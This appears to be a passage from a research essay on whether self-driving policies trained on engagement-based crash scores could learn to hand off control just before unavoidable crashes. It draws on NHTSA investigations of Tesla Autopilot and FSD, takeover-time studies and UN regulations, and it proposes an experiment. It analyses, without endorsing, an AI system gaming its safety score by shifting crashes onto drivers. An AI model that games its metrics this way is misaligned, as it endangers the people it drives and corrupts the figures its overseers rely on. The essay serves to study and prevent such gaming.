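Without a window, the policy keeps driving, because it can still hand off just before a crash and the crash won't count against it. With a five-second window, that crash would count, so the policy's best choice is to hand off now, before anything has gone wrong. The early handoff carries no penalty, because any crash at the slip road would come six seconds later, outside the window. The window therefore prevents one bad handoff but creates a reason for another, which will happen fifty times for every crash the policy keeps out of its score.

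Whether the early handoff does harm depends on whether the driver is watching the slip road, but that still doesn't affect the score. A thirty-second window would count the outcome against the policy. To avoid this, the policy would have to hand off 900 metres before the trouble, and a car's sensors can detect few individual hazards that far ahead. The policy could still use a map to predict roadworks, or detect that fog is getting thicker.

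Real crashes give some idea of how much is visible more than five seconds before impact. NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard in 109 of the crashes in which an Autopilot car hit something in its path.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

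In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), the hazard was visible before a five-second window would have opened. Autopilot evidently did not respond to these hazards in time, so it can't have been using the opportunity to hand off before the window. But a system that sees as well as an attentive driver could have done so. As perception improves, systems will be able to foresee more crashes before a fixed window opens, so a five-second window will protect less than it does now.

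### What the driver gains and what the system is charged with

A counting window also pushes handoffs earlier, so even a policy trained only to maximise its score would give drivers a usable warning. At 108 km/h, a handoff outside a five-second window leaves the driver at least 150 metres, compared with 30 metres for the last-second handoff. Braking to a stop on a dry road takes 64 metres, so a driver who brakes within 2.9 seconds avoids the crash.

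Koopman writes that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger, and he calls the five-second window an intentional choice that removes some crashes from the rate. He expects that a 30-second window would reveal more crashes to which the system contributed. That seems likely, since a longer window can only add crashes. Outsiders can't count how many it would add because, as Koopman notes, Tesla withholds relevant parts of its NHTSA reports from the public.

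The number matters because Tesla probably counts a crash just outside the window as manual driving. Tesla compares 382 major collisions with FSD (Supervised) to 12,668 in manually driven cars with active safety features. If 38 of those manual collisions had happened six seconds after a handoff, moving them to the FSD count would raise the FSD rate by about 10% but lower the manual rate by only 0.3%.

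A long window has the opposite fault, because it counts the driver's later mistakes against the system. Someone may switch the system off to leave the motorway and run a red light 25 seconds later. Suppose drivers disengage the system after every 10 km and then continue at 108 km/h. For every 10 km the system drives, a 30-second window also counts crashes from the next 900 metres of human driving, but the crash rate is still calculated over 10 km. If the human and the system crash equally often, the published rate is 9% too high. With a five-second window, it would be 1.5% too high. The error could be larger in practice, as drivers often disengage just before something difficult.

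Most of this is easy to correct by adding the distance driven inside the window to the total. It also matters much less in training than in a published rate. At the ordinary risk of 2 deaths per billion kilometres, 900 metres of driving lowers the policy's expected score by less than 0.00002 points, which would hardly discourage a sensible handoff. Under a reporting duty, an irrelevant crash only adds a report to file and read, because investigators can look at what happened. A 30-second window is therefore less of a problem for NHTSA than for a company's headline figure. This is a reasonable argument for having two different windows, but it doesn't explain why one should be five seconds. A company could publish the rate for several windows, and statistical tests can detect crashes that cluster just beyond one.

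### Two tests on real crashes

The Autopilot investigation is one test of the five-second rule. Autopilot combined a steering function, Autosteer, with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off Autosteer by accident, by turning the wheel hard enough to override it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. NHTSA listed one injury and no deaths from these crashes.

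In 43 of the 55 crashes, the driver had overridden Autopilot's steering less than five seconds before impact. Under a rule that considered only the moment of impact, the steering would have been off in all 55. A five-second window would recover 43 (78%) and miss up to 12. NHTSA doesn't give the timing of those 12, so it is unclear how many a thirty-second window would recover. Because these crashes followed accidental disengagements by drivers, not handoffs by the system, they can't show how a policy trained to avoid having crashes counted against it would behave. They do show that, for at least one kind of crash in which control ended without the driver noticing, a short window catches most cases but can still miss about a fifth.

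A crash in Houston on 18 August 2025 tests whether people apply the rule when it is inconvenient. According to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*, a Tesla Cybertruck with FSD engaged was approaching a fork on an overpass, where the road curved right, but it went straight on and hit a concrete barrier. The driver injured her back, neck and wrist, and is suing Tesla. After a video of the crash spread online, Musk wrote, "Logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing."

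The driver's lawyer agrees that she disengaged the system before the impact, but says she did so because it was already failing to take the curve, and that by then it was too late to correct the car's path. Electrek takes her side, arguing that four seconds was not enough. The calculation supports her less clearly. The video appears to show the car at motorway speed. If that was 108 km/h, the car was 120 metres from the barrier when she took over and needed 64 metres to stop on a dry road, which left her 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. An alert driver might have managed that, but one who had been trusting the system to take the curve might well not have.

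Tesla's published method counts this crash against FSD because the four seconds in Musk's account fall within its five-second window, so here the window works as its defenders say it does. Electrek reports that many of Tesla's supporters took the same four seconds as proof that the system was not to blame. The driver may share the blame, but that is a separate question from whether the crash counts. But if she had grabbed the wheel two seconds sooner and still hit the barrier, Tesla's rate would have excluded the crash, while NHTSA's reporting window would still have included it.

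## The case that handing over to the driver is the right response

Defenders of the handoff say that a Level 2 system that can't cope should return control to the driver, even shortly before a crash, because the driver's job is already to watch the road and step in. In the model's terms, they claim that D_hand, the expected number of deaths after a handoff, is often lower than D_stay, the expected number if the system keeps driving. If so, a score that rewards handoffs mostly encourages the safer action, but it does so only because it leaves out crashes that happen after a handoff.

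### What a driver can add

The case for handing over to the driver is strongest when the system has a fault. Suppose low sun blinds the front camera in a bend and the system can no longer detect the lane markings. If it keeps steering, it does so without reliable data on where the road goes. An attentive driver can see the bend, so handing over should save lives even if the handover takes a second or two.

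Drivers also see hazards that the system misses, but they can act on them only if the car lets them. Under the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems, the assistance must not harm the driver's control. When NHTSA compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems, it found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and that its Autosteer feature switched off when they did. The other systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from getting involved.

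A handoff doesn't have to leave the car unprotected, because automatic emergency braking can stay active. If it brakes as early and as hard as the driving system would have, the car loses no crash mitigation, and the driver may be able to steer around the obstacle.

Let p be the probability that the driver prevents the crash after a handoff, and r the probability that the system prevents it if it keeps control. If the crash would kill the same number of people either way, D_hand is below D_stay exactly when p is greater than r. With a blinded camera, r is low, so even a slow driver is more likely to prevent the crash. If the system detects the lorry four seconds ahead and its brakes work, r is close to 1 and few drivers could match it.

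Missed hazards don't justify a handoff, though, because a system that has failed to detect a lorry has nothing to trigger one. The driver has to intervene unprompted, which is a good reason to make overriding easy. A system that hands off an unavoidable crash just in time must have detected the obstacle well enough to predict the crash, and such a system can usually brake as well. The best cases for handing over, such as a failed sensor, therefore overlap only partly with the lorry scene.

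### How long drivers take

The value of p depends mainly on how much notice the driver gets. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator, often with something to read or watch, while the car drives itself. An alarm sounds or a hazard appears, and the researchers measure how long the person takes to brake, steer or press a button. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

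The experiments produced 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds (standard deviation 1.45, range 0.69 to 19.79). The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no need to hurry. In urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds.

Level 2 drivers took 2.14 seconds on average to take over, against 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above, which gives some support to those who defend handing over. What the driver was doing mattered more than the level of automation. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds in experiments that directly compared drivers with and without one. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over, so an owner who hasn't done it for months may be slower than these averages suggest.

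Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual response times could have been much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. They add that the meta-analysis measured how soon people responded but not how well.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and also found that some drivers respond much more slowly than most. They concluded that no fixed amount of notice suits every driver and situation. From 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, they calculated a mean response time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the mostly simulated experiments. The means for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Most of these drivers were probably professional testers who were expecting trouble,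 so an ordinary owner would probably be slower.

The lorry scene shows roughly what such response times mean on the road. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 2.32 seconds to respond to an audible alarm, with a standard deviation of 1.29 seconds. The calculation below assumes that response times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, that each driver brakes at the full 8 m/s² as soon as they respond, and that nothing else slows the car. The driver has to start braking at least 1.9 seconds before impact to prevent the crash, so five seconds' notice leaves 3.1 seconds to respond.

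| Notice before impact | Drivers who respond before impact | Drivers who respond in time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9% | 0% |
| 3 seconds | 78% | 13% |
| 5 seconds | 96% | 80% |
| 7 seconds | 99% | 96% |
| 10 seconds | over 99% | over 99% |

The three-second row is probably too pessimistic, because people respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers with three seconds' notice took 1.14 seconds on average and drivers with seven took 3.04. If a driver with three seconds' notice responded in 1.14 seconds, the distance needed to stop would be within about half a metre of the distance to the lorry. So perhaps half of drivers would stop in time, rather than the 13% in the table. In other respects the table is too optimistic, since real drivers may hesitate, brake gently or be asleep.

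None of this justifies a handoff one second before the crash. By then the crash is unavoidable, so p and r are both zero and the crash can only be made less severe. The system can start braking at once, while about nine drivers in ten would not respond before the impact. The handoff would be harmless only if emergency braking worked equally well after it, and even then it would do little except change the records.

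Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between notice and outcomes as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the notice exceeds the time a driver needs and get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long. One reason is that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The handoff six seconds before the slip road, which a five-second counting window encourages, would be a false alarm 49 times in 50. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier reviews, including one that judged less than seven seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver and another that judged ten seconds adequate.

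### Drivers in real crashes

People in a simulator know that someone is watching them, and they are usually alerted by an alarm when they need to act. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined mostly had to notice the danger themselves, and they did much worse. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78% didn't steer or steered less than a second before it.

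Drivers often had time to react. In more than half of the frontal crashes that NHTSA could time, the hazard was in view for at least five seconds. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, killing someone. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

The drivers in these crashes had also met the driver-engagement criteria Tesla used before a December 2023 recall. A driver could therefore have passed the system's check and still not have been watching when it handed over the car. Designating the driver as the fallback doesn't raise p, even though it gives the driver a duty.

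However, these figures can't show how often drivers fail, because they include only crashes and leave out successful takeovers. Suppose drivers in one fleet face 10,000 dangerous moments and crash in 100 of them, while drivers in another face 200 and also crash in 100. Drivers could brake late or not at all in 82% of the crashes in both fleets, even though the first group fails 1% of the time and the second fails half the time.

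Crashes of test cars suggest that trained supervisors do better, though the same gap limits what these crashes can show. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a set of NHTSA slides, covers 1,437 crashes of light vehicles with Level 4 or 5 systems. Some of the cars carried a safety driver, a person employed to supervise the system. In about three in ten of the crashes with a safety driver aboard, both in 2021 and in the first half of 2025, the driver deliberately disengaged the system before impact. So alert people often take control before a crash, though by then it may be too late to prevent it.

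Taking over can also make things worse, but Espeland's data don't show how often. Among sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way, the test car struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 crashes after the safety driver had disengaged the system, and in 1 of 30 when the system stayed engaged with a safety driver aboard. The difference may only be because safety drivers step in when their car is about to hit something. Estimating D_hand would require records of every handoff, including those that end harmlessly.

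### Rules for the moment of transfer

The problem is harder at Level 3 because the person in the driver's seat may legitimately be watching a film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

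Under this regulation, a system that reaches its limits issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. The car switches off any film on its built-in displays as soon as the demand begins. If the driver doesn't resume control during the transition phase, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre to reduce danger to people in and around the car. The system must be able to bring the car to a stop. The driver can override the system at any time, but doing nothing doesn't put the driver in control.

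When a crash is imminent, the system should perform an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or mitigate it. A crash counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. At 108 km/h, stopping at 5 m/s² takes 90 metres, so the crash in the lorry scene becomes imminent three seconds before impact. It becomes unavoidable 1.1 seconds later, and the system should be braking hard by then.

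The United Nations regulation thus separates asking the driver to take over from giving up control, two steps that the case for the handoff tends to treat as one. Asking can help if the driver is able to handle the situation better than the system, but giving up control before the driver has responded has no benefit unless the system's own actions have become dangerous. A score that counts only crashes while the system is engaged penalises the safer sequence, because a system that follows the regulation and brakes until impact is still engaged when the car hits.

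The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the regulations that the responsible UN forum could amend in June 2026, so details of the 2023 text may have changed. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems at the same session. The rules consist of two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and the new UN Regulation No. 185. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists safe fallback and the management of transitions between automated and manual control among their requirements.

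*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the requirements for driving systems that depend on a fallback user, someone who must take over on request. Such a system must verify that this person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, it must bring the vehicle to a safe and controlled state by itself. The designer would therefore have to use information about the driver's attention, which an engagement-based score gives a policy no reason to use.

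The new rules don't yet bind anyone automatically. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Each country uses its own process to decide whether to adopt the global technical regulation, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country can decline by giving written notice of the reason.

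Enforcement will also depend heavily on manufacturers' own evidence. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, both texts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Consumer Reports (2026) wants US crash reports to state whether the system issued a request to intervene or started moving to a minimal risk condition, which would help investigators distinguish a proper transfer of control from a sudden release. None of this covers Level 2 systems such as FSD (Supervised).

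### A system that takes control before a crash

Tesla has started rolling out Automatic Collision Evasion, which does the reverse of a last-second handoff. Notebookcheck's *It may soon be impossible to crash in a Tesla* (9 September 2026) reports that the feature can switch on FSD (Supervised) while a person is driving, if a frontal collision looks imminent and braking alone won't be enough. The car can then steer, brake and accelerate by itself. The feature works only on divided highways below 85 mph (137 km/h), with working steering and no pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

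The feature can also step in when the driver isn't paying enough attention, for instance while reaching towards the back seat, or may have disengaged FSD by accident. Such accidental disengagements resemble the 55 Autopilot crashes in which drivers seem to have switched off the steering without noticing. Tesla has evidently judged that the software may do better than the driver in these situations, which would mean that p is below r.

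Suppose 1,000 people are driving manually towards crashes that would kill 500 of them, and automatic evasion would reduce the deaths to 100. These figures, like those for the fleet, are invented.

| | Driver keeps control | System takes control |
|---|---|---|
| Real deaths | 500 | 100 |
| Deaths in an engagement-based score | 0 | 100 |
| Deaths in a whole-outcome score | 500 | 100 |

The engagement-based score penalises the system for saving 400 lives, so a policy trained on it would learn not to take control. With 20 km left to drive after the evasion and the usual penalty of 10,000 points per death, taking control can earn 20 points, while an expected 0.1 deaths subtracts 1,000. The policy would take control only if it could keep expected deaths below 0.002, however many people would die otherwise.

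A counting window doesn't correct this, because the system is engaged at impact. Under Tesla's published five-second rule, a major collision after a failed evasion should count against FSD, unless the company treats these activations separately. A successful evasion would remove a collision from the manual-driving figures that Tesla compares with FSD's. Either result makes FSD look slightly worse, so Tesla's decision to release the feature is evidence that the published rate doesn't determine what its engineers build. The evidence is weak, since a feature that prevents crashes also helps sell cars.

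A system that takes control from the driver also creates risks. Notebookcheck points to years of complaints about phantom braking, in which Teslas braked hard for no real reason, and warns that giving FSD more authority could bring back false alarms. A car that swerves around a nonexistent obstacle could cause a crash that an attentive driver would not have had. Whether the driver or the system should have control therefore depends on which has the better view of the road at that moment, so a rule that always favours one will sometimes be wrong.

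### When a handoff helps

Defenders of the handoff are right that a human is sometimes the better driver, even at short notice, but the takeover experiments suggest that one second is rarely enough. If an alarm sounded seven seconds before impact, nearly all drivers like those in the phone experiment could stop from 108 km/h on a dry road. A fully distracted driver may need closer to ten seconds.

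The driver also has to be attentive, or able to become attentive in that time, and the system needs better evidence of this than the checks that the drivers in the Autopilot crashes had passed. If the driver doesn't respond, the system should keep slowing the car, as Regulation 157 requires at Level 3. The driver's help then adds to whatever the system can still do, and asking for it should rarely cause deaths.

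A fault can justify giving up some control before the driver has responded. A system that has lost the lane markings may have to stop steering, but it can usually still slow down. In the lorry scene there is no such fault, because the system has detected the lorry and its brakes work. It should have warned the driver much earlier, and with one second left it should keep braking until the driver takes over or the car hits the lorry.

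## Whether any driving system has learned this, and what it would take

People who suspect that a driving system already hands off crashes to protect its record usually cite an NHTSA finding from June 2022 that Tesla's Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before the crash. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA had found 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot drove into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, injuring 15 people and killing one. In most of them, the car gave a collision warning just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking at least slowed the car.

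This closely resembles the lorry scene, but NHTSA did not conclude that Autopilot gave up control to keep crashes out of Tesla's figures. It was investigating whether Autopilot made drivers worse at supervising the car. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) still described the problem as controls that might not prevent crashes when drivers weren't engaged.

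An average also doesn't show when Autopilot disengaged in each crash. The average would be 0.75 seconds before impact if Autopilot disengaged at that point in all 16 crashes, but also if it kept control until impact in 12 and disengaged three seconds before impact in the other four.

Disengaging in the last second wouldn't have improved Tesla's published crash rate either, because Tesla was already using its five-second window by 2021. It could only have helped in an argument about who had control at impact, for example in court.

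These cars are also unlikely to have learned the habit from a reward. Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), said in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that a single neural network, which turns camera images into driving actions, had driven the cars for the last few years. He said it had replaced a design with separate parts for perception and planning. Most or all of the 16 crashes probably involved the older design, in which engineers wrote more of the driving decisions as code.

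### What could end control in the last second

Late braking by the driver is one ordinary explanation, because braking ends the system's control and drivers in the Autopilot crashes often braked very late or not at all.

Emergency braking is another possible explanation. If Autopilot turns off when emergency braking starts, it would usually do so very close to impact. This could account for about half of the 16 crashes.

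Engineers may also have written a rule that makes Autopilot abort when it can no longer find a safe path or, as suggested for release D, when its sensors disagree. The last possibility is gaming. Somebody may have written the rule to improve the crash figures, or training or release selection may have favoured software that behaved as if it had such a rule.

The car's logs could separate these explanations.

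| Explanation | What the logs should show |
|---|---|
| The driver braked or steered | A brake or steering input immediately before control ends |
| Emergency braking took priority | Control ends as emergency braking starts, and continues until impact in crashes without it |
| Engineers designed an abort for faults | The same fault code each time, including on trips that end safely |
| The handoff follows a score | Control ends mainly before crashes the system can predict, without driver input or a fault, and the timing shifts in software trained or selected under a different counting rule |

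In August 2022, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of this (NHTSA, 2022). For each crash on a list, it requested the timing of collision warnings, emergency braking and the driver's steering, accelerator and brake inputs, but not when or why Autopilot disengaged. It also asked how Tesla compiled its public safety report.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It sorted them into groups such as frontal collisions, loss of grip and accidental steering overrides, but had no group for crashes in which Autopilot itself disengaged just before impact. It set aside 131 crashes as indeterminate and another 81 because they were unrelated to Autopilot or Autopilot was not fully engaged, so a few such handoffs could be among them. The lack of a group for these handoffs is some evidence that they are not common, but the evidence would be stronger if NHTSA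 had reported what ended Autopilot's control in each crash.

### Crashes in glare and fog

A later investigation concerns a system that often failed to warn the driver in time. In March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis (EA26002), an advanced stage of a US defect investigation. It covers about 3.2 million Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

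FSD relies on cameras, so Tesla added a degradation detection system meant to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs their view and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this system either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

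The last-moment alerts in these crashes don't show that FSD had learned to time handoffs to improve a score. A policy has to predict a crash to time a handoff before it, and FSD apparently kept driving because it hadn't detected anything to hit. NHTSA also describes only missing or late alerts, which doesn't establish that FSD disengaged.

In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the timing data that its 2022 list had left out. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) covers which visibility conditions make FSD disengage, "handing over control to the driver", the time between the alert and the disengagement, and any braking or steering the car carries out at or before that point. The answers could show whether Tesla designed an abort for poor visibility and how much notice it gives, but they would reveal less about an encounter with a lorry in clear weather. The request uses a 15-second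 window to decide which crashes to include, so NHTSA now uses two different windows.

Other gaps in Tesla's records could look like gaming. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. In an earlier audit, NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. It reported the fatal crash in EA26002, which happened in November 2023, to NHTSA in June 2024. A crash can therefore be missing from the figures for months even if the driving system did nothing unusual.

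### Whether imitation rules it out

Sceptics have a good argument if FSD's network learns to imitate good human driving, as Tesla says it does. Recordings of people driving manually contain plenty of braking before a crash but no handoffs, because the person is already in control. A network that only copies those recordings has no example of a handoff to learn from.

Recordings made while FSD is driving include moments when the driver takes over. Tesla asks drivers to select a reason after they take over, to help it improve the system, according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026). If Tesla trained a network on these recordings to predict when the driver will take over, the network could learn that takeovers often happen just before trouble, and could reproduce that pattern without being rewarded for it. This is only a possibility, as the notes don't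 describe such training.

Tesla also no longer trains by imitation alone. According to the April 2026 release notes in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, Tesla upgraded its reinforcement learning stage. It trained on difficult examples from its fleet and, for small animals, added rewards for "better proactive safety". Elluswamy had explained in 2025 why imitation alone may not be enough. A network can do very well when tested against recorded driving and still drive badly, because on the road its actions change what happens next.

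Tesla has built a simulator to deal with this, in which a second neural network generates the views from all eight cameras and updates them as the policy steers and accelerates. Elluswamy suggested using it for reinforcement learning by letting the car drive for a long time and checking that it doesn't hit anything. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), Elluswamy again said the simulator could be used this way.

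Other developers have also trained driving policies by exposing them to the consequences of their own driving. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy in photorealistic copies of real places. They argue that a policy trained by imitation can mistake things that merely accompany an action for its causes. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, describes training a policy in simulation on situations its own actions produce, then deploying it in a real driver-assistance system. Neither method implies that the policy can hand off control.

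Reinforcement learning can make a rare action common if the action is available and earns more reward, so a driving system could learn to hand off even though human drivers never demonstrate it.

### Five conditions for learning the habit

Five things would have to be true for a policy to learn to hand off unavoidable crashes. The research column refers to simulators that researchers could adapt, not to experiments they have already run.

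| Condition | Tesla's FSD (Supervised) | Research simulators |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can end its own control, directly or indirectly | Probably not directly, but perhaps indirectly | Yes, if the researcher adds a handoff action |
| The reward stops when its control ends | Not public | Yes, if the researcher ends the episode there |
| It predicts the crash before the counting window opens | In some crashes | Yes, in suitable scenes |
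| Training includes enough unavoidable crashes | Possible in Tesla's simulator | Yes |
| The score drives training or release decisions | No public evidence of an engagement-based score in training | The researcher decides |

#### Ending its own control

Elluswamy said in June 2026 that FSD's network has only two outputs, the next steering and the next acceleration. If that list is complete, the network can't disengage itself, and no reward could teach it to. But Tesla can add outputs. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that the feature for selecting drive or reverse now uses FSD's gear predictions. A signal that releases control would be a similar addition.

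Tesla has a practical reason not to add one. Since June 2026 it has used the same model for FSD and its driverless Robotaxi service. A network that learned to pass difficult moments to a human would poorly suit a car with nobody to take over. The same applies to Waymo's driverless cars.

Some part of FSD's software other than the driving network presumably decides when to disengage. NHTSA's questions suggest that this may include the degradation detection system. If engineers adjusted that system's thresholds to reduce counted crashes, FSD could start handing off unavoidable crashes without the driving network having learned to do so, and an investigator who examined only the network would miss the cause.

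The network controls acceleration, so it might also end its control indirectly, by leaving the braking to the emergency system. If emergency braking counts as the end of FSD's control in the logs, a policy trained on an engagement-based score would score better by not braking before an unavoidable crash. This could be worse than an ordinary handoff, because the car would lose braking time and the driver might get no warning until the emergency system acted.

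Tesla reports 74–84% fewer emergency-braking activations with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This gives some reason to doubt that FSD relies on emergency braking in general, though Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic density, weather or time of day. If FSD relied on emergency braking only in unavoidable crashes, the extra activations would be too few to show up in these figures.

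Sudden braking or swerving could also make the driver take over. In the lorry scene, the crash becomes unavoidable 1.9 seconds before impact, and fewer than half of drivers like those in the phone experiment would respond within that time. The car should brake suddenly anyway, so a policy that learned to do so to make the driver take over would drive well by accident. Swerving into the next lane would be much more dangerous.

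#### Stopping the reward

Tesla hasn't published its reward function, so nobody outside the company can say what happens to the reward when FSD's control ends. In a simulator, it is easy to stop the reward by accident. The policy supplies the actions while it is driving, but after a handoff the simulator needs a model of the human driver. A designer who doesn't have one may end the episode at the handoff, which also stops the reward.

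#### Predicting the crash

FSD can respond to some crashes before they happen. In an example Elluswamy showed in 2025, the car in front spun towards a barrier, and FSD was braking at about 4 m/s² before that car hit the barrier and bounced back into its lane. In the EA26002 crashes, however, FSD failed to detect vehicles directly ahead.

A policy can hand off only the crashes it predicts, which limits how much it can improve its score. Suppose the invented fleet predicts half of its 1,000 unavoidable crashes and hands those off. Its counted deaths would fall from 200 to 100, but actual deaths would total 350. With a five-second window, the policy would also have to learn which avoidable situations tend to end badly.

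#### Enough crashes in training

Ordinary driving contains far too few crashes for a system to learn to hand off the unavoidable ones. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* quotes Tesla's latest safety report, which gives one major collision per 9.67 million km with FSD engaged. At an average speed of 60 km/h, a single simulated car would have to drive for about 18 years to produce one. Only some of those crashes would become unavoidable early enough for the system to hand off control before impact.

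Developers get around this by choosing difficult scenes. Elluswamy showed a recorded motorway scene that Tesla's simulator had altered so that another car cut across FSD's path, with everything else unchanged. Researchers have also extracted rare dangerous events from driving logs, generated variations of them and trained policies on the results with reinforcement learning. These methods are meant to teach a policy to avoid crashes, but in some of the harder variations a crash will probably be unavoidable.

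The policy also has to try a handoff in some of those scenes. Suppose a designer adds a handoff action to a network trained by imitation, and the network, which makes ten decisions a second, chooses a handoff once in a million decisions. In the lorry scene, it makes about 20 decisions between the crash becoming unavoidable and the impact, so it would try a handoff in one such crash in 50,000. If the designer made it choose a handoff in 1% of decisions to explore the action's effects, it would try one in 18% of such crashes.

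Designers often penalise a policy for moving too far from the one that imitation produced, because reinforcement learning could otherwise undo what the network learned from human drivers. Let β be the number of points this penalty subtracts for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Treat the unavoidable crash as a single choice between driving on and handing off, and ignore the few points the policy could still earn by driving. For the best policy,

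odds of a handoff after training = odds before training × e^(λ·D_stay/β).

In the lorry scene, λ·D_stay is 2,000 points. Suppose the odds of a handoff start at one in a million. The best policy then hands off in about 2% of these crashes if β is 200, and in 99.8% if β is 100. If the odds start at zero because the network has no handoff action, they stay at zero whatever the reward.

The argument from imitation is therefore conclusive if a handoff is impossible, but if one is merely rare, the result depends on how much the designer penalises unusual driving compared with deaths. The formula also gives the best policy, which real training may never reach.

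#### Training or selecting on the score

The case against FSD having learned the habit is strongest here. Tesla's statements about its rewards cover collisions and proactive safety, and nothing in them suggests that deaths stop counting when the driver has control. Its release notes also describe changes that favour keeping the system in control. Version 14.3 recovers from temporary faults without the driver's help, which Tesla says reduces "unnecessary disengagements", and the June update shows owners how far they have travelled without an intervention.

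A score that penalises interventions would normally discourage handoffs, and could even make a system keep control for too long, as in the earlier example of fog. But the effect depends on what counts as an intervention. When Tesla launched version 15 in November 2026, it claimed a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate" without defining the term. A system could improve that rate by handing off first if it counts only takeovers that the driver starts, but not if it counts every disengagement in a dangerous situation.

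The same uncertainty applies to release decisions. Elluswamy said that Tesla replays old failures in its simulator to check whether newer software handles them properly. Whether such a test would reward a handoff depends on whether the simulation continues after it. NHTSA has noticed that Tesla's internal documents often use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and has asked how Tesla defines and measures them. Until Tesla publishes those definitions, outsiders can't rule out that some internal score favours a badly timed handoff, though that isn't evidence that one does.

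### An experiment that could settle whether it is learnable

No published experiment appears to have given a driving policy a handoff action, stopped its penalties at the handoff, and measured what it did before unavoidable crashes. The closest results come from much simpler tasks. In the imitation experiments, agents took the nearest way to end the episode, and in Langlois and Everitt's test, policies behaved well only during the simulated check.

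These results make it plausible that a policy would find a way to avoid a penalty if doing so increased its reward. They don't show whether it would find one after learning from human drivers, or while it had to recognise a fast-approaching crash from camera images. No human took over from the agents, so the experiments also couldn't measure how much harm a handoff did.

Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could train a policy on human driving, add a handoff action and continue training with reinforcement learning in a simulator. After a handoff, a simulated driver would take over, with response times from the takeover experiments. The researchers would record every death, including those the policy's reward omits.

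They could train four versions that differ only in how a handoff affects the score or whether the policy has that action.

| Version | Crashes that count against the policy | What the argument predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based score | Only those while it has control | Handoffs soon after a crash becomes unavoidable, even if the driver is asleep |
| Five-second window | Also those within five seconds of a handoff | Few late handoffs, but more early ones before risky places such as the slip road |
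| Whole-outcome score | All crashes | Handoffs mainly when the driver is likely to do better |
| Engagement-based score without a handoff action | Only those before the driver or emergency braking takes over | Swerving or delayed braking that ends the policy's control |

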